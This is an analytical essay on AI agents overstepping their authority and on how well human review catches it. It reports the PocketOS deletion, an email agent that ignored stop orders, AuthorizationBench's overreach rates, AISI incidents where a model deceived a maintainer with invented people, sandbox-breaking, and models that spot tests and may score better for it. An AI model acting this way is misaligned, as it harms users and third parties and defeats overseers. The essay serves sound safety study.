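On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking and payment software to car-rental businesses. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, published about 30 hours later, while the data was still missing.

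According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the volume, which held live customer data, in nine seconds.

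Railway confirms, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume, although nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway's system carried out the request immediately because the token was valid. If the same deletion had been made through Railway's website, the customer would have had 48 hours to undo it.

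The two companies disagree about the tokens and the backups. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project and environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make this choice obvious. Crane also wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume, leaving a three-month-old copy as the newest usable one. Railway says it kept separate copies elsewhere, that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that it recovered all the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, from Tom's Hardware, also reported the recovery and noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement. The damage was therefore temporary, but Crane wrote that it left rental offices without booking records on a Saturday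 morning, with customers at the counter.

The "confession" in Crane's title is weaker evidence than he suggests. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken every principle it was given. But a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. Cuadros and Maiga treated their own agent's later account as secondary evidence for this reason. The agent's account of guessing fits the sequence of events and may well be right, but the deletion request and the token are much firmer evidence.

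The rule the agent quoted against itself banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule's literal wording didn't cover deleting a storage volume, though anyone who understood its purpose would apply it to a database too. Crane also alleges that Cursor's advertised safeguards against destructive actions failed. He cites other users' complaints, but his post contains no technical record of whether those safeguards were active.

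### Losing an instruction in a long session

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had been sorting email with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a personal computer. In February 2026 she used it on her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting messages anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog and described the screenshots, which show the agent running commands to move everything older than 15 February to the bin, except for messages on a list to keep. Over three minutes, Yue asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

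Yue attributes the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, which can leave out an important condition. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue says this removed her instruction. This is a simple case of distribution shift, because the test inbox was too small to reveal the fault.

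The screenshots are good evidence of the commands and the ignored messages, but no published log confirms Yue's explanation. Compaction could have removed her original condition, but that doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop. Perhaps the software didn't pass new messages to the model until it had finished the current job. Reports of the damage also differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete her emails.

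### AuthorizationBench

Well-known incidents can't show how often agents overreach, because nobody counts the sessions in which they behave. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published AuthorizationBench, a set of tests designed to measure this. They began with 44 real cases from forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers, and wrote an "authorization contract" for each:

A = (I, C, O)

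- I is the instruction, in the user's words.
- C is the list of completion criteria. The agent completes the task if it meets at least one of them.
- O is the list of out-of-authorisation actions. The agent oversteps if it takes at least one of them.

The agent receives the instruction but not the two lists. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and suggests consulting a forum. An agent found the right fix, but it also posted sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. Zhang and colleagues judge completion and overreach separately, so this run counts as both.

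They then created 242 more tasks by changing one feature of an existing one, such as the subject area or the source of pressure on the agent, bringing the total to 286 tasks in ten areas, including finance, travel and healthcare. The tasks run in a simulated environment that doesn't block forbidden actions, because the aim is to learn what an agent does when it can overstep. The agent can always finish the task without taking a forbidden action. A simulated user answers questions and refuses improper proposals, but never intervenes unless the agent contacts it first.

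The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before acting) and in three harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and manages its memory). Across all 24 combinations, agents overstepped in 1,315 of 6,864 runs, or 19.2%. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

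GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in the third, so a model's rate in one product may not apply to another.

Agents exceeded their scope about as often in the runs they completed (19.1%) as in those they didn't (19.7%). In one failed run, a user had asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a target figure in its workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and kept looking until it ran out of steps.

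The table shows overreach rates by model. The two columns on effort cover all 286 tasks. The last two cover 87 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the pressure to overstep comes from a malicious instruction, such as a planted command or a forged approval, in one task and from ordinary circumstances in the other.

| | Low effort | High effort | Malicious instruction | Ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
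| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All | 19.3% | 19.1% | 17.6% | 23.5% |

More reasoning made no difference on average, but it affected two models in opposite ways. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about 3 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5 got worse by about as much, and both changes were unlikely to be due to chance. A developer can't assume that more reasoning will keep an agent within its limits, and would have to measure the effect for each model.

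Ordinary pressures caused more overreach than malicious instructions in all four models, although the difference for GLM 5.3 could be due to chance. These pressures arise when the permitted method takes more steps than a shortcut, when an urgent item sits next to the ones the user mentioned, or when someone without authority suggests that an extra step would be kind. A convenient shortcut doesn't look suspicious, whereas a planted command looks like an attack, and developers train models to give less weight to instructions found in outside material. Attackers aren't necessarily the smaller danger, because the test's malicious instructions were prepared in advance, while a real attacker can keep trying until something works.

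Agents also overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm as when it would not. In 91 matched pairs, the rates were 17.9% and 20.8% of runs, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. More than a third of all overreach came from tasks where it did no direct harm, so a test that counted only damage would have missed those cases.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. In 24.3% of cases, the agent overstepped at least once in the three runs. If each run had an independent 19% chance of overreach, the figure would be about 47%. Assuming overreach was about as common on these 30 tasks as on the full set, a given agent seems to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks and handle the others safely. A tester will therefore often find this kind of weakness on the first or second try.

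The paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. That conclusion is too strong, because every task in the benchmark derives from a case in which an agent had already overstepped and includes some pressure to do it again. Everyday requests are probably safer on average. The benchmark could also understate the problem, because it counts only the actions listed in each contract and not other ways the agent oversteps.

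The tasks are also short, with a limit of five minutes and 35 turns, so they can't reproduce a session like Yue's or permissions that build up over weeks. The services, records and users are all synthetic. An AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it on overreach in 97. In one disagreement, the user had asked the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person considered that overreach, while the AI judge accepted the extra details as context. Even with a written contract, it can be unclear how much a short instruction authorizes.

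### Overreach in user reports and incident records

Most other tests of agents measure only the harm that agents do. Zhang and colleagues note that *ROGUE* (Tien, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a study of misaligned behaviour in ordinary computer use, also involves well-meaning users and no attacker, but they class it as a benchmark that scores outcomes. An agent that deleted a few worthless emails without permission would pass that kind of test.

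Two taxonomies instead start from what people report. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent did a delegated task in a way its user hadn't expected. An AI classifier found 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the cases into 23 categories.

Agents that kept running without making progress were the largest category, at 15.4% of the cases. Work outside the task made up 7.5%, and consequential steps taken without asking made up 4.2%. Together, these two and three rarer kinds of overreach (bypassing security controls, stepping outside an assigned role and giving too much power to other agents) account for about 14%. Another 13% were violations of an explicit instruction, some of which would count as overreach under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Users complained more than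 three times as often about agents that acted without asking as about agents that asked too much.

These shares don't measure how common each failure is. People post about what annoys or alarms them, programmers dominate the communities, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people had checked. To test this directly, Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users written examples of each category and asked whether they had experienced it. The resulting ranking had practically no correlation with the one from Reddit. Participants also thought that more serious failures were harder to notice. If so, collections of complaints may leave out serious overreach because nobody noticed it.

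Wang and colleagues examined 695 incidents from two public databases, most of them based on press reports. They coded 261 as boundary violations, in which an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Boundary violations made up about 38% of incidents whether a person was involved at every step (170 violations) or the agent worked largely by itself (91 violations). Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such counts, which reflect what journalists choose to cover.

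When a person was present, the violation was usually a single bad output, such as a professional headshot in which an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin. Agents working alone affected other systems and other people. After a volunteer rejected one agent's contribution to a software project because an AI had written it, the agent researched the volunteer and published a post accusing them of discrimination.

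The 14% and 38% figures can't be compared with each other or with AuthorizationBench's 19.2%. Mittal and colleagues count any departure from what the user expected, so their categories would cover the harmless email deletions. Wang and colleagues include only incidents with bad consequences, but they count an unwanted change to a photograph as a boundary violation. The only finding all three sources support is that overreach happens in ordinary use, without an attacker.

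### Mistaking a live system for a test

An agent can also stay within the permission it was given and still do something unauthorised, because it is mistaken about what environment it is in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Testers had given the models simulated targets to attack and told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later counted four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner, and found nothing else as serious in a search that included 9.2 million transcripts. Much of the fault lies with the people who set up the tests, because they gave the models a false description of the situation.

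In July 2026, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, went beyond their test and took action against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models attempted a security challenge on a simulated network in 122 runs, and an agent took such action in ten of them. AISI counted 19 actions in total. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

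In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm only after the agents had been active for days, because nobody was watching the runs as they happened.

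The results are poor evidence of how often a commercial product would behave this way, because the test conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, as it normally does to measure a model's full ability, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task couldn't be solved within its limits. That would push any persistent problem-solver towards improper methods, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. The results do show that a leading model could deceive real people for days in pursuit of a task, without anyone asking it to.

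At first, AISI couldn't tell whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI's follow-up, makes it less likely that the agent attacked them by mistake. When researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful, so it could apparently recognise the harm, but this didn't restrain it during the task.

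### Lower rates and suspicion of being tested

Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's replays, and Anthropic found a large improvement in its own tests. In one test, Anthropic places a model in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with deliberate gaps, and records whether it uses files or credentials from outside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it took a token from an unrelated file, so this kind of overreach has already caused trouble in practice.

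Newer models don't always improve on earlier ones. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that the Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The tests kept a model with a known tendency to overreach from reaching the public. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

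Models increasingly suspect when they are being tested, which makes all such results harder to interpret. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

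A model could match Mythos 5.2's score by learning to recognise tests, without otherwise improving. For example, a model might still use outside resources in 39% of scenarios when it suspects nothing, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test 92% of the time, its overall rate would be 0.08 × 39%, or about 3.1%, the same as Mythos 5.2's.

The real improvement is probably larger than in this extreme case. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same sandbox test, and if it is among the recent models that voiced suspicion less often, it seems a model can score low without being as suspicious as Mythos 5.2. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, since a model that believes its victims are fictional has less reason to hold back. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down, so counting written suspicions gives only a rough idea of how far to trust the 3.1%.

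## How much human review catches

People stopped some of the agents that overstepped. A lab's investigator interrupted an installation nobody had wanted, and a software maintainer rejected the malicious code from Mythos 5. Cases like these support the common assumption that a system is safe enough if a person approves what it does. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing reviewers deliberate errors and counting how many they catch. Reviewers have caught anywhere from about 5% to more than 80% of the errors, depending on the conditions.

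### Bainbridge's ironies

The main reasons to doubt human review are older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who must also watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both watching and taking over harder.

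Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, and they may not know what state the process is in. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process.

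Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can alert people to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". Even an operator who concentrates fully can't follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

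If this is right, reviewers should catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves, because a reviewer who rarely sees an error gets less practice and has less reason to look. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of it from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggestions supposedly from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

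| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a bad suggestion. The study compared good advice with bad, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping. The size of the effect may also differ in a hospital. A radiologist whose software was wrong 30% of the time would probably learn to distrust it within weeks. If the software was wrong once in a hundred cases, the radiologist would have less reason to suspect it and might be more likely to accept its errors.

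Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors did no harm on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. About 70% of participants chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

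Doctors did far better in an experiment on sepsis treatment. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure before seeing the AI's recommendation, which was unsafe for two of the six. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from being carried out automatically, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse tried to talk them out of their decision, they changed the dose only 5% of the time.

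The radiologists saw the suggestion while deciding, whereas these doctors had already committed to a dose and could compare the suggestion with it. These doctors were also under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them easier to reject.

The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If one dose in a hundred were unsafe, doctors with the same rates would stop about 35 safe doses for every unsafe one they stopped. That may be acceptable in intensive care, where a doctor who rejects the AI's dose can give another reasonable one, but elsewhere it would remove much of the benefit of automation.

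### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of how people review AI agents, the experiment behind a change to the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before most actions, such as running a command on the user's computer. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In auto mode, a separate automated reviewer checks each action and blocks those it considers risky.

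A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Under the uncaught-error formula, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day with a 1% error rate would have about 86 uncaught errors a day at a catch rate of 13.6%, compared with 10 at a catch rate of 90%.

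Human review would have added little to auto mode. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands auto mode missed, an even lower share than testers caught overall. These 116 commands seem to have been harder for people too.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with people paying less attention after repeated approvals. Some of it might also come from differences between testers, since someone who approves everything without reading gets through more prompts.

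Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The setting was also artificial, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Developers may look harder at commands that could destroy their own work. The 89% also doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

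These are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a working developer's catch rate. But developers would need a catch rate more than six times as high on their own projects to match auto mode, and evidence from real use also favors auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing.

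### What the reviewer can see

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. They aren't necessarily being careless, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands that a perfect reviewer would also approve. But when Claude presents plans for whole tasks, users reject 39% of the plans, so they are evidently reading them. Some of those rejections are surely about taste or approach rather than safety.

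A plan is easier to judge than a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the prompts in existing products and finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the most common type, a raw command on a single line, gives them the least. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in setup.py run, including code that deletes other files.

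That paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that the review process contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect of the action clear. Some reports involved both problems. More careful reading would have done little in the first group, because automatic approval left those users no prompts to read.

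Developers who carefully check an agent's finished work don't necessarily check its actions along the way as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so even an excellent code review can miss it. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The survey can't show why, but heavier users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts.

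*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that someone who keeps approving an action may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so it may be a mistake for software to treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust and stop requesting it.

### Withdrawing oversight by degrees

People who use an agent for long enough tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

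Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. It argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because such rules add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and considers it more important that people are in a position to intervene.

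The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but it is weaker evidence that they catch dangerous actions. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. An interruption is also likely to come too late when the damage happens as fast as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

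People were also less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. Claude classified the actions and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it less practical to approve each one but also gives an agent more chances to go wrong.

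By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. Some 62% had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for commands or switched off permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Users can take these steps one at a time without ever deciding to stop reviewing commands. By the time auto mode replaced manual review as the default, many users had already stopped reviewing.

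### Do agents degrade their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to do their own job while also checking the agent's choices, anticipating side effects and remembering what it has already done. Tired users fall back on quick judgements, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time, people who delegate their work get less practice at it and lose some of the knowledge they need to spot errors. Newcomers may never acquire that knowledge.

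Developers often train language models on human approval, which may create a feedback loop that the industrial plants Bainbridge described didn't have. If tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may reward a model for producing more of them, which encourages even shallower review. This would be a form of reward hacking in which the flaw in the scoring is the reviewers' judgment. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show it happening in a deployed system.

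The evidence is strongest for short-term fatigue, where the testers' decline from 17% to 5% fits Mitchell and colleagues' account well. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Much of it comes from people's own reports and studies of other kinds of AI use, and the rise in interruptions among experienced users is some evidence against it. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle how much people might learn with better tools and more practice.

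A common reply is that people should review less often, at points where their judgement matters. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree. They suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together, and reserving approvals for decisions that need a person. They also recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, as the intensive-care doctors did. Breaks and rotation would limit fatigue, and the reviewer could be someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval.

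An experiment with everyday tasks shows that reducing the number of approval prompts isn't enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group had to approve each action, and in another, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

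The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. By a rough calculation from Yan's figures, the rules group blocked about 40% of the overreach, and the group asked about every action blocked about 60%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead under the rules.

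People who had to approve or reject each action did much better here than Anthropic's testers, and about as well as the automated reviewer. But they had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they had more reason to stay alert than people reviewing a real agent that rarely oversteps.

Directing attention to doubtful cases looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of the advice in each case, based on assessments by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval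 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit depends on the other models detecting the error. If they all made the same mistake as ChatGPT, its advice would get a green light, which might make the physician less careful than no rating would.

### When people and AI work as a team

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but about 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone.

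The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people and an AI system had to spot fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis. Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. For example, people who are barely above chance at spotting fake reviews will often overrule the AI when it is right.

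In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

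These averages measure a reviewer's value only indirectly, because they give every case about the same weight. A reviewer who wrongly overrules ten harmless decisions and stops one catastrophe lowers average accuracy but may still be well worth having. The meta-analyses do undermine the idea that adding a person automatically makes a system more accurate.

Human review may add little when the data changes, even though people can draw on knowledge the model lacks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of three difficult tasks, in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike the training data. People can help a lot when their mistakes differ from the AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems beat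 either alone because their different errors cancelled out.

### When removing a reviewer matters

Removing a reviewer removes a safeguard if that person would have had good grounds to reject a wrong decision and time to act on them. Before Robodebt, Australia's compliance officers, who could get real payslips, were such a safeguard. So was the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code, who had a project to protect and no stake in the agent finishing its task. An automated check with only the agent's information could not easily have replaced either of them.

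Human review is close to a formality when a developer is facing the sixtieth raw command of the day and needs it approved to get on with their work. Going by Anthropic's experiment, removing that review without replacing it would lose roughly one catch in twenty, and an automated reviewer would more than make up for the loss. Keeping the review can even do harm if managers believe it works and therefore give the agent wider access.

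An organisation can test a reviewer by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Choosing how many to plant is hard. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, but planting only a few errors gives a rough estimate of the reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. The planted errors should also resemble the ones the organisation fears most, because a nurse who reliably spots a tenfold overdose may still miss a plausible dose meant for another patient.

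Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such changes are rarer than routine commands, so a person has time to spend several minutes working out what each one would do before approving it.

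## Safeguards that work when nobody is watching each step

A person can study a few high-stakes changes closely, but an agent may take thousands of routine steps a day. Some safeguards reduce uncaught errors, U = N × e × (1 − c), by limiting N, the number of things a system can do. Others reduce the harm from each error, which the formula doesn't include.

### Permissions, separate systems and limits

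The surest way to stop a system from deleting a database is to withhold the access it would need to do so. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, applies the idea to agents. It recommends credentials that expire when the job ends and advises against letting agents change their own privileges. If the PocketOS agent's token had worked only for web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete the volume.

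Enforced permissions limit what an agent can do even if it misreads the request, loses an instruction in a long session or pursues the wrong goal. They don't prevent bad decisions within those limits. A sepsis system that is allowed to order only antibiotics, for example, can still order them for hundreds of patients who don't need them.

Knowing which tools to restrict can also be hard. Yan built a program that applies rules such as "never delete anything" across many tools, using a language model to work out what each tool does from its description. On 100 unfamiliar tools, chosen to include difficult ones, the model identified the main action correctly for 90%, but its full list of actions matched people's labels for only 69%. The program asks the user when the model is unsure, but it could apply the wrong rule when the model is confident and mistaken.

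Separating test and live systems protects against an agent that mistakes one for the other. If the two have different credentials, a command meant for the test copy fails when it reaches the live system by mistake. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS lacked this protection because its tokens let the agent reach across environments. Someone also has to check the separation before relying on it, since a configuration mistake connected the security tests to the real internet. Even working separation can't guarantee that a system will behave the same way after release, as with Yue's email agent, which had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

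Rate and spending limits cap the damage from repeated errors. A purchasing agent limited to $200 a day can waste at most $200 before a daily check, or $1,400 before a weekly one. The limit has to block any action that would exceed it, which Knight Capital's account limit could not do. These limits don't help when a single action does all the damage, as the PocketOS deletion did. A limit that suits an ordinary day may also block useful work in an emergency.

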